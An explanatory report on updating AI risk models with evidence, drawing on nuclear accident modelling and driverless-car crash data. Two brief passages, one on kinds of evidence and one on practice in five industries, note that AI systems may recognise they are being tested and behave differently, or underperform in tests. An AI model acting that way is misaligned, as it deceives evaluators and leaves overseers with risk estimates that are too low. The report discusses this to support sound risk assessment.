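# Updating AI risk models from safety experiments and deployment data

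## Risk models, their parameters and the evidence that could change them

An AI risk model is an explicit description of how a hazard, such as a language model's skill at writing malicious code, leads to harm, such as the money that companies lose to extortion. It contains quantities from which an analyst can compute a probability or an expected size of harm. Those quantities are its parameters: how many criminal groups use a certain method, how often each group tries it, what share of the tries succeed. (The numerical weights inside a neural network, which engineers also call parameters, are a different thing.)

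Nuclear engineers have used models of this kind since the 1970s. They are new for AI, and many of their numbers come from expert judgement because data on harm traceable to AI use are scarce. Updating a risk model means revising it when evidence arrives from tests, controlled trials, incident reports or records of use. This is routine in some industries but largely unsolved for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists combining such evidence into coherent risk models as one of the field's open problems.

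### Frequency, probability and harm

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take over a formula from older safety engineering:

risk = frequency of attempts × probability that the whole sequence succeeds × harm per success

For deliberate misuse, risk modelers calculate the frequency of attempts as the number of actors times the attempts per actor per year. AI could increase the number of actors by drawing in people who would never have tried, and the attempts per actor by letting established attackers work faster. Modelers also divide an attack into steps, each with a probability of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker needs every step, the overall chance of success is the product of these probabilities. If either of two independent routes is enough, and they succeed with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the chance that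 at least one works is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂).

In a hypothetical case, criminal groups email fake invoices to companies' accounts departments. The fraud succeeds only if a clerk believes the email and the money leaves the account before the bank stops the transfer.

| Parameter | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 40 | 60 |
| Probability that the clerk believes the email | 0.20 | 0.30 |
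| Probability that the transfer goes through | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss per successful fraud | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $3.0 million | $6.75 million |

The baseline is the value when AI gives no meaningful help. Uplift is the change from that baseline caused by access to an AI system, here $3.75 million a year. When two parameters rose by half, the expected loss more than doubled. Errors compound in the same way, so a modeller who slightly overestimates several parameters can greatly overestimate the risk.

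*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) treats point values as unreliable for events with so little history. It sorts likelihood and severity into order-of-magnitude bands, and multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it and the probability that harm follows. The bands reflect uncertainty better than point values do, but they respond less to evidence. A finding that raised the expected loss in the invoice example from $6.75 million to $8 million would leave it in the same band.

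### Capability thresholds and computed risk

Large AI developers mostly test a new system, compare the result with a capability threshold set in advance, and add safeguards if the system reaches it. Murray and colleagues object that this procedure never computes the risk, because a capability is only a source of risk. A system that wrote flawless fraudulent invoice emails would cross the same threshold whether five groups or fifty were ready to use it, but the expected loss would be ten times higher with fifty.

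Other industries state their limits in units of harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They also cite the British nuclear regulator's view that a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers are not bound by any equally specific limit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for risk estimates, but developers can satisfy it with a qualitative grade such as "moderate".

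One argument for the thresholds is that they need only one measurement, while the invoice model needs five numbers, most of which someone would have to guess. Ziosi and colleagues themselves warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Murray and colleagues answer that a number can at least be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, its builders have reason to revise it, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage is consistent with almost any outcome. Their argument is weaker when there is little evidence available to correct the number.

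### What each kind of evidence observes

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an AI system completes under the test's conditions. In red-teaming, specialists try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, and the results show what they could obtain with their skill and time. A controlled uplift trial measures uplift directly by comparing people with and without access to an AI system, but only for the trial's task and participants. An incident report documents a real event to which an AI system contributed. It shows that such an event can happen, and often how, but it leaves out attempts that failed or that nobody noticed.

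Usage records cover how often people use a system and for what purpose. Analysts can use them to measure exposure, which is the amount of use (such as queries answered or miles driven) over which they count incidents. They need this measure to turn a count of incidents into a rate. Ziosi and colleagues find that these records are limited. They report that some developers publish high-level anonymised statistics, that incident databases depend on voluntary reports, and that nobody systematically connects data on where AI systems run with data on the resulting harm.

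Most of this evidence therefore serves as an indicator, something measurable that bears indirectly on a parameter. An experiment's result may differ from the corresponding real-world quantity, a gap known as transfer error. For example, an experiment may use paid volunteers in place of criminals, or a practice network in place of a bank's. An AI system may also recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

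Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming and uplift trials as the most comprehensive of these sources. They still build on benchmarks because trials are expensive and go out of date with each new AI system, and because there were too few incident reports to analyse statistically. To convert a benchmark score into a risk-model parameter, they ask experts how likely a crime group with full access to an AI system would be to complete a given step of an attack if a given task were the hardest the system could reliably solve. "Reliably" means more than nine times in ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts interpolate between the answers.

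The resulting curve is a linking function, a rule that turns an indicator's value into a distribution over a parameter. Experts can draw the curve, as here, or analysts can fit it to data where both quantities are known. The experts' numbers come from a protocol called expert elicitation. Each expert estimates alone, the group discusses the differences, each expert revises in private, and the organisers aggregate the results. For every number, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence in the range. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field where the harm would occur.

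Once the curve exists, an analyst can easily read off a new parameter value from a new benchmark score. But checking that the curve is right requires observing the parameter, no matter how many benchmark scores are available.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The standard way to revise a number in light of evidence is Bayesian updating. The prior is the probability distribution over a parameter before the evidence, the likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence for each possible value of the parameter, and the posterior is the distribution that results from combining them. Updating requires this statistical sense of "likelihood", whereas in risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the word is a synonym for probability.

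Suppose an analyst of the invoice fraud thinks it equally probable that AI help leaves the clerk's chance of believing the email at 0.2 or doubles it to 0.4. The average is 0.3, the value in the table. A company then releases complete records of ten AI-written attempts, and in four of them the clerk believed the email. The likelihood of this result, meaning the probability of exactly four successes in ten attempts, is about 9% if the true chance is 0.2 and about 25% if it is 0.4. The second likelihood is nearly three times the first, so the probability that the true chance is 0.4 rises from 50% to 74%. The average becomes 0.35, and the expected loss rises from $6.75 million to about $7.8 million.

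This works because the records directly measure what the parameter describes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same procedure for AI, with expert belief as the prior and, as evidence, something like a new evaluation result. But an evaluation score doesn't come with a likelihood. The analyst would need to know how probable that score is if clerks believe 20% of the emails, and how probable it is if they believe 40%. Those probabilities can only come from a linking function, and its errors carry over into the posterior.

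*CENTRY* (2026) starts with prior beliefs about the safety of an AI system's datasets, hardware and algorithms before deployment, and updates them continually from the system's interactions in operation. To estimate expected loss from these beliefs, an analyst would still have to connect the safety of each component to harm.

Some uncertainty remains however much data an analyst has. Even an analyst who knew that each of the 3,000 yearly attempts succeeds with probability 0.075 could not predict exactly how many frauds will succeed next year. The average is 225, but natural variation would put most years between about 195 and 255. Uncertainty about the parameter matters more in this example, because the two values for the clerk imply averages of 150 and 300 frauds. Further records would shrink that gap.

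When disasters are rare, a decade without one barely helps to distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 5% annual risk. Ten years would pass without a disaster about 90% of the time if the annual risk were 1%, and still about 60% of the time if it were 5%.

Risk models do not always separate variation in outcomes from uncertainty due to limited knowledge. In their simulations, Murray and colleagues draw parameter values at random from the experts' distributions and leave out variation between outcomes. They acknowledge that this probably understates the total risk where a few enormous losses dominate. Touzet and colleagues prefer a family of risk curves, in which each curve shows the variation in outcomes and the distance between curves shows how unsure the analysts are. A single curve combines the two, so readers cannot tell whether more research would narrow it.

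### Three kinds of revision

New evidence may require new parameter values, as with the ten emails. This is the smallest revision, since the rest of the risk model stays the same.

Evidence may also discredit a linking function, the curve analysts use to infer real-world effects from benchmark scores. For example, AI systems with top scores on a benchmark of persuasive writing might turn out to help fraudsters no more than systems with mediocre scores do. Analysts would then have drawn the wrong inference from accurate scores. Correcting the function would change the estimate for every AI system assessed with it, including those nobody has retested.

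A risk model can also have structural error, a fault in its form that no change of parameter values can repair. Suppose some groups abandon email and telephone the clerk with a cloned voice. If each attempt can use both routes independently, and the telephone route succeeds 2% of the time, the probability of success rises from 7.5% to about 9.4% and the expected loss rises to about $8.4 million, even though every number in the original table was correct. Touzet and colleagues give a subtler example, in which attackers learn from their failed attempts. A risk model that treats those attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

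Murray and colleagues structure their risk model as a Bayesian network, a graph of variables in which each has a probability distribution conditional on the variables that point to it. Such networks often include a "leak" term for routes to harm that the modeller has not thought of. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, and they acknowledge that their scenarios favour attacks with precedent. They defend this for a twelve-month horizon because they expect novel attacks to make up a small part of the risk over that period.

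Experts may also disagree about a risk model's structure before anyone has assigned a number. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project built an early formal model, a network of contested hypotheses about advanced AI that output the probabilities of various failure scenarios. The model needed probabilities elicited from researchers, but the team could not start by collecting them because researchers disagreed about what the terms meant. The team began instead with an exercise in which participants sort cards bearing the terms into groups and explain their choices.

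Evidence that contradicts a risk model rarely shows which part of the model to change. If the predicted tenfold rise in damage does not occur, there may be fewer attackers than the experts supposed, the linking function may be too steep, or the model's structure may omit defenders who also use AI. Murray and colleagues add that AI capabilities and attack statistics both change from month to month, which makes it hard to attribute a change in one to the other. They plan to register predictions before uplift trials begin, because a trial holds more of the circumstances fixed.

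### Practice in five industries

Touzet and colleagues reviewed the use of risk models in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. National regulators often require the modelling, and international bodies often specify its form. All five industries combine probabilities with deterministic analysis, which checks whether a system withstands a fixed set of severe events, however unlikely. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb after an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. Banks estimate their probable losses and also undergo stress tests against a prescribed recession. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, certifies boats only on facts that can be verified, which rules out probabilistic estimates. Elsewhere in submarine engineering, analysts have used Bayesian techniques to assess the risk of fire in new lithium-ion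 batteries, which had no past record.

Cybersecurity is the field most similar to AI misuse, but its data are poor because many victims don't disclose breaches. Attackers also adapt to each new defence, so models built on past attacks soon become outdated. Much like a capability threshold, a widely used scoring system for software flaws measures severity but largely leaves out the probability that anyone will exploit them.

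The paper credits risk modelling with part of the safety gains in these industries, but a survey of practice cannot separate that contribution from the effects of better engineering or stricter inspection. The paper recommends a similar mixture for AI, including deterministic proof against harms that Touzet and colleagues consider so severe that their probability must be zero. Updating cannot provide such proof, because no finite series of clean tests can reduce a nonzero probability to exactly zero. The paper accepts that present AI systems do not allow such proofs either. It also warns against using a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) in place of a risk model. People who set out to argue that a system is safe may never map the ways it could fail.

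For the probabilistic part, Touzet and colleagues want developers to continually revise risk models using evaluations, incidents and red-team results. They also call for research to validate inferences from laboratory tests to real-world risk. They expect the task to become harder as AI improves. Benchmarks stop distinguishing between systems once most score near the maximum, and if a system routinely underperforms in tests, every estimate based on those tests would be too low.

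## Nuclear power: updating accident models from operating experience

Few reactors have suffered a core melt, but reactor pumps, valves and power lines fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. A nuclear risk model combines these counts to estimate the probability of a core melt. Analysts can estimate a pump's failure rate directly from pump failures, so most of the updating needs no linking function.

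### How WASH-1400 computed the chance of a core melt

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, had to rely on a poll of experts to estimate the probability of a severe accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

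In 1972 the commission began a proper calculation under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its successor as regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its report number. The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a first failure in the plant and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had records for individual pumps, pipes and valves, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail even if it had never done so.

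A small example shows how the diagrams work together. Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if the emergency pumps then supply no water. Either of the two pumps can supply enough water, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. Both run on one electrical panel, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. In the fault tree, the system fails if both pumps fail (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001) or if the panel fails (0.001), for a total of about 0.0011. Multiplying this by the leak rate in the event tree gives about 1.1 core melts per million reactor-years.

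Rasmussen's team examined thousands of such paths and added up the probabilities of those that ended in a core melt. They estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of five in either direction.

### What the reviewers criticised and what NRC withdrew

After a congressman complained about the study's executive summary, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found the method sound. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were sure the uncertainty was greater than the study's factor of five.

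One reason was how WASH-1400 treated shared causes of failure, like the electrical panel in the miniature example. An analyst who overlooked the panel would put the chance of system failure at 0.0001, eleven times too low. WASH-1400 often had no data on such causes, so it took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate. For example, it estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. The optimistic estimate assumed that the rods fail independently, so if one fails once in 10,000 attempts, all three fail once in a trillion. The pessimistic estimate assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean is one in a billion, about 500 times lower than the ordinary average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this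 procedure "boggles the mind".

Operating experience also suggested a higher probability of shutdown failure. A test at a German reactor of American design found the whole emergency shutdown system inoperable. NRC staff counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would stay hidden for about two weeks on average, so they put the chance that the system would fail when needed at roughly 6 in 100,000, four to five times WASH-1400's estimate.

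Rasmussen's team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty range. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut one of the calculated risks tenfold. Other errors made the estimate too high. For example, the team did not account for operators improvising, which had helped during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

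Lewis and colleagues did not object to expert judgement as such. They compared experienced engineers to racetrack bettors, whose odds match the results closely over the long run. They worried more about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's main pressure vessel. One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that any such analysis could show with high confidence that core melts are much rarer than the operating record alone could prove.

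NRC accepted the criticism in January 1979. Hendrie (1979), its chairman, sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and called the estimate of overall risk unreliable. The summary had put the chance that one of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people in a given year about equal to the chance that a meteor would kill that many in an American city. But the commission kept the method, and NRC told one correspondent that it had not withdrawn its support for WASH-1400. Staff could still use the study to compare accident sequences or designs, since an error that affects both sides equally cancels out, but they could not use its probabilities as the principal basis for a decision. They had rarely done so. NRC staff searched for past uses of the study, and the survey that Lewis (1979), a commission lawyer and not the chairman of the review,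 sent to a licensing appeal board identified only three that needed reconsideration.

Lewis and colleagues also wanted new failures, reactor-years and reliability estimates to enter the calculation "in a formal and continuing manner". WASH-1400 had been a one-time calculation with no provision for such updates.

### Updating the rate of an event

Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003), in *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, set out the standard methods for NRC. For a rate, such as leaks per reactor-year, the analyst assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate λ. The number of events x during an exposure T then follows a Poisson distribution, and the likelihood is proportional to λˣe^(−λT). The usual prior is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. Multiplying prior and likelihood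 gives

λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) × λˣe^(−λT) = λ^(a+x−1)e^(−(b+T)λ)

This is the shape of another gamma distribution, Gamma(a + x, b + T), so

posterior mean = (a + x) / (b + T)

The prior therefore acts like an earlier record of a events in b reactor-years, and the analyst simply adds the new record to it.

Suppose the prior for the leaking pipe has a = 0.5 and b = 500 reactor-years. Its mean is 0.5/500 = 0.001 leaks a year, the value in the miniature example. If one leak then occurs in 100 reactor-years, the posterior mean is 1.5/600 = 0.0025, and the estimate for core melts rises in proportion, from 1.1 to about 2.75 per million reactor-years. The new data alone would give a leak rate of 0.01, but they cover only 100 of the combined 600 reactor-years. If there had been no leak, the mean would have fallen only slightly, to 0.00083.

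The uncertainty changes more than the mean. Before the leak, the central 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.000004 to 0.004, a range of nearly a thousandfold. Afterwards it runs from about 0.0003 to 0.0065, or about twentyfold, because the leak has ruled out the very low rates that the prior allowed.

The calculation is slightly different for a pump that either starts or fails to start, because exposure is measured in attempts. A beta distribution replaces the gamma, and x failures in n attempts change a prior mean of a/(a + b) to (a + x)/(a + b + n).

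These formulas are valid only if the rate is constant. A pump that is wearing out fails more often as it ages, so an average over its whole life would understate its current failure rate. The handbook therefore includes statistical checks for trends over time and for differences between plants.

### Industry-wide data as the prior for one plant

A plant may well run for ten years without losing its outside power supply, so its own record is weak evidence of how often such losses happen. Analysts usually take the prior from the rest of the industry. They fit a gamma distribution to the spread of rates across plants, then update it with the plant's record.

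In a training example from the NRC, the industry prior for loss of outside power is Gamma(1.58, 43.96 years), with a mean of about 0.036 a year, or one loss every 28 years. The plant has had one loss in 9.2 years, a rate of about 0.11 a year. Updating the prior with this record gives a posterior mean of (1.58 + 1)/(43.96 + 9.2), or about 0.049 a year, which is one loss every 21 years.

The fitted value of b depends on how much the rate varies between plants. If all the plants had nearly the same rate, b would be far larger than 44 years, and one more event at one plant would hardly change that plant's estimate. Widely varying rates would make b small, and each plant's estimate would then depend mostly on its own record.

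Starting from a prior based on industry data keeps analysts from overreacting to one bad year at a plant, but it can also make a plant that is worse than the others look safer than it is. The prior is appropriate only if the plant belongs to the same group as the plants that supplied the data. Analysts need to remove the plant's own events from the industry data before they update, or they will count those events twice.

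### Living risk assessments

Updating a leak rate does not change the diagrams. But plants replace equipment and rewrite procedures, and a diagram of the old plant would then give the wrong answer even if every failure rate were exactly right. Engineers call a risk assessment "living" when they keep it up to date with the plant. They typically add new failure data every few years and revise the diagrams when the plant changes.

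In the miniature example, the owner might give the second pump its own electrical panel. Each pump would then fail, through its own fault or its panel's, about 1.1% of the time. The chance that both fail, disabling the emergency system, would drop from 0.11% to about 0.012%. This ninefold reduction comes from removing a connection in the fault tree, so no count of leaks or pump failures could have revealed it.

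A risk assessment may even become out of date because people fix the problems it finds. In the pressurised-water reactor that Rasmussen's team studied, the largest contributor to the core-melt estimate was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in one direction only. By 1978, as Lewis and colleagues reported, the industry had dealt with the problem in the reactors that had it, so the published estimate no longer described them.

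Engineers must also decide which old data still apply. If a plant has replaced a pump, ten years of failures of the old pump may or may not be useful evidence about the new one. The formula does not help with this decision because it treats every recorded event as equally informative.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was running at 9% of full power when a relief valve stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it and the pressure fell. But the instruments showed a rising water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure in the cooling system, because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into it. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and closed a second valve in the same line, and the core was not damaged.

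In February 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that the same sequence at full power could well have uncovered and damaged the core, and he proposed clearer instructions for operators. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later found that neither the company nor the NRC, which had also investigated the event, had passed such instructions to other plants before the accident.

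In September 1978, almost a year after the Davis-Besse incident, Lewis and colleagues considered whether early signs of accidents missing from WASH-1400 might already have appeared. They wrote that any such signs had "so far escaped recognition", with the possible exception of the Browns Ferry fire.

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, which was running at nearly full power. Its operators also cut back the emergency cooling after they saw the water level rise. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped.

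The accident revived interest in WASH-1400, which had ranked small leaks, operating disturbances and human error among the important contributors to risk. In a history of WASH-1400, the NRC describes the study as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

Better parameter values would probably not have prevented the accident. Adding the stuck valve at Davis-Besse to the record would have raised the estimated failure rate somewhat but left the operators' instructions the same. WASH-1400's model had some structural error. The study analysed a pressurised-water reactor from a different manufacturer, and fault trees of that period dealt mainly with equipment failures and steps that operators omitted. They could not easily represent a crew turning off working pumps because its instruments were misleading.

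But the Babcock & Wilcox engineer had described the missing path a year before the accident, so the main fault was in the flow of information. NRC had also been slow to use what WASH-1400 did contain. Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the findings on small leaks, operating disturbances and human error. The important warning is easier to pick out after an accident. Engineers at the time had many fault reports to consider and no common scale for ranking them.

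### Precursor analysis

The NRC established such a scale in 1979, following a recommendation by Lewis and colleagues. In the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, analysts enter real partial failures into a risk model of the plant. They mark the broken equipment as failed and leave everything else at its usual probability of failure. They then calculate the conditional probability of core damage, which is the chance that the remaining defences would have failed too.

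Suppose the pipe in the miniature example leaks and one of the two emergency pumps fails to start. The core now depends on the other pump and the shared panel, so the conditional probability of a core melt is about 0.011. With both pumps available, it would have been 0.0011. The leak with a failed pump deserves much more attention, even though the core survives in both cases.

Many precursors involve faulty equipment that nobody happened to need. NRC lists several from 2024, including a backup diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania that was out of order for 96 days and one at the FitzPatrick plant in New York with an oil leak that counted for 195 days. For these the analysts calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In the miniature example, with the updated leak rate of 0.0025 a year, the loss of one pump for 96 days adds

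0.0025 × (0.011 − 0.0011) × 96/365 ≈ 0.0000065

or about 6.5 in a million. NRC classes such a fault as a precursor if the increase is at least one in a million, so this one would qualify. The public can search all the precursors in an online database. The latest yearly review, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026), appeared in June 2026.

The conditional probability is only as accurate as the risk model used to calculate it. If analysts in 1977 had entered the stuck valve at Davis-Besse into a model in which operators always leave the emergency pumps running, they would have calculated a reassuringly low probability. Adding up the conditional probabilities of many precursors also cannot provide an independent check on a plant's estimated core-melt rate, because analysts use the same diagrams and failure rates to calculate both.

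An event report contains more than a list of failed equipment. An analyst could have used the Davis-Besse report to count another stuck valve, and also to add a branch that the accident model lacked, in which operators misread the water level. Finding a missing branch like this requires reading the report closely.

### The conditions that make counting work

Reactors keep the same basic design for decades, so a pump failure ten years ago is still evidence about the chance of one today. AI developers replace their systems far more often. Plants also record operating hours and test runs, so analysts know the exposure over which failures were counted. And analysts observe the same kind of event whose rate they want to estimate. For example, they use past losses of outside power to update the estimated rate of such losses.

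American plants must also report significant faults to the NRC. Without that requirement, the estimated failure rate could be badly wrong. If a type of pump fails 20 times in 1,000 reactor-years and the owners report only ten of the failures, the posterior will settle near 0.01 failures per reactor-year when the true rate is 0.02. More data with the same underreporting would narrow the distribution around the wrong value, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

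Even in nuclear power, some parts of the model do not meet these conditions. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced by WASH-1400's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added negligibly to the risk. Severe earthquakes are too rare at any one site for counts of them to test that conclusion, and years without a core melt provide only an upper bound on the rate of core melts. Engineers can learn more from those years through precursor analysis, but only where they already have a model of the further steps that would have led to a core melt. Incidents involving AI systems could likewise serve as precursors only where a model already exists of the steps from incident to accident.

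## Driverless cars and AI incident databases: deployment data with and without a count of use

Driverless cars meet most of the conditions that make counting work for reactors. Operators know how many miles their cars have driven, a federal regulator requires them to report crashes, and a crash is the harm itself rather than an indicator of it. The main condition they don't meet is that the system stays the same, because developers revise the software often. Public databases of AI incidents cover many more kinds of harm, but they don't record how much people use the systems involved.

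### What a clean record can show

A fleet that has never killed anyone still has some unknown fatality rate. Suppose each mile carries the same small probability p of a death, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

At the 95% level, an analyst can exclude any rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so

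upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

Kalra and Paddock applied this to road deaths in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads per 100 million miles of driving. To show a lower rate, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, which could rule out only rates above 230 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly 200 times the human rate.

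The test is hard to pass. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a fleet that is equally safe would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. The chance would be 22% for a fleet twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. Testing the rate of a more common event takes less driving. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could show a lower rate with about 4 million injury-free miles.

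The 95% means that a fleet more dangerous than the limit would rarely have produced such a clean record. It is not the probability that the fleet is safer than human drivers, which the analyst can calculate only with a prior.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The gamma prior that nuclear analysts use would work here too, but when the data contain no deaths, the shape of the prior largely determines the answer, and choosing a curve for mathematical convenience adds assumptions that nobody has justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor only for their confidence that the fatality rate meets an engineering target and for the lowest physically plausible rate. Many priors fit these two statements. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

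In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets a target of being 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple back-up system that brings the car to a safe stop. The claim being assessed is only that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. With a clean record, the least favourable prior puts the 90% probability exactly at the target rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. If the 10% were at much higher rates, clean driving would quickly rule them out.

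The odds in favour of the claim therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the driving record must multiply the odds by about 2.1. The chance of a clean record over 69 million miles is 99% if the car meets the target and 47% if it is only as safe as a human driver. The ratio of these chances is 2.1, so 69 million miles are enough, which is a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who started with 10% confidence would need 476 million miles.

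The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the assessor's 90% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing such a figure on how often earlier systems with similar proofs of safety were found to be free of faults, but driverless cars have few predecessors of that kind. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than the target, however many clean miles the car drives.

With one death on record, the assessor would need about 1.6 billion miles, by the same formula, to make the claim that 69 million miles without a death supported. This is because the least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lowest plausible rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death per quadrillion miles. A death would be very unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is that safe. The requirement now also depends on the assumed minimum rate, which made no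 difference before the death. With a minimum of one death per trillion miles, the assessor would need about 920 million miles.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The comparison counts vehicles involved in crashes, whoever was at fault.

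| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row implies three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is consistent, at the 95% level, with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. About 183 crashes involved injuries of any kind, so the interval for that reduction is narrower, roughly 79% to 85%. These intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark.

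Waymo has now driven almost as far as RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. At the 2024 national rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's distance, so even a record of no deaths would barely pass the test.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles and separates 11 types of crash. Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. In the June 2026 figures, the smallest injury reduction Waymo lists is 48%, for rear-end crashes.

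The size of the benefit also depends on which crashes an analyst counts. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work for Waymo, made an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later comparison of crash types, the published version of that study found 80% fewer vehicles in injury crashes but only 55% fewer in police-reported crashes.

### Roads, reporting and software

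Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a poor choice of comparison roads could create or hide a large difference between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

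This weighting can change the benchmark considerably. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, shows this with one driverless fleet in San Francisco. The fleet first drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, it moved into denser areas, where the matching human crash rate was over 30% above the county's. If Waymo's overall benchmark were 30% too high, correcting it would lower the injury reduction from 82% to about 77%.

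Some differences between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark remain. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the hour because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's current cities also get little snow. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison measures the effect of replacing an average driver, which is a lower standard than an attentive, sober driver in a new car.

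Insurance claims offer a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. The study found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. It doesn't depend on police reports, but it still doesn't compare Waymo's cars with sober drivers alone.

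Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers often don't call the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are on those measures.

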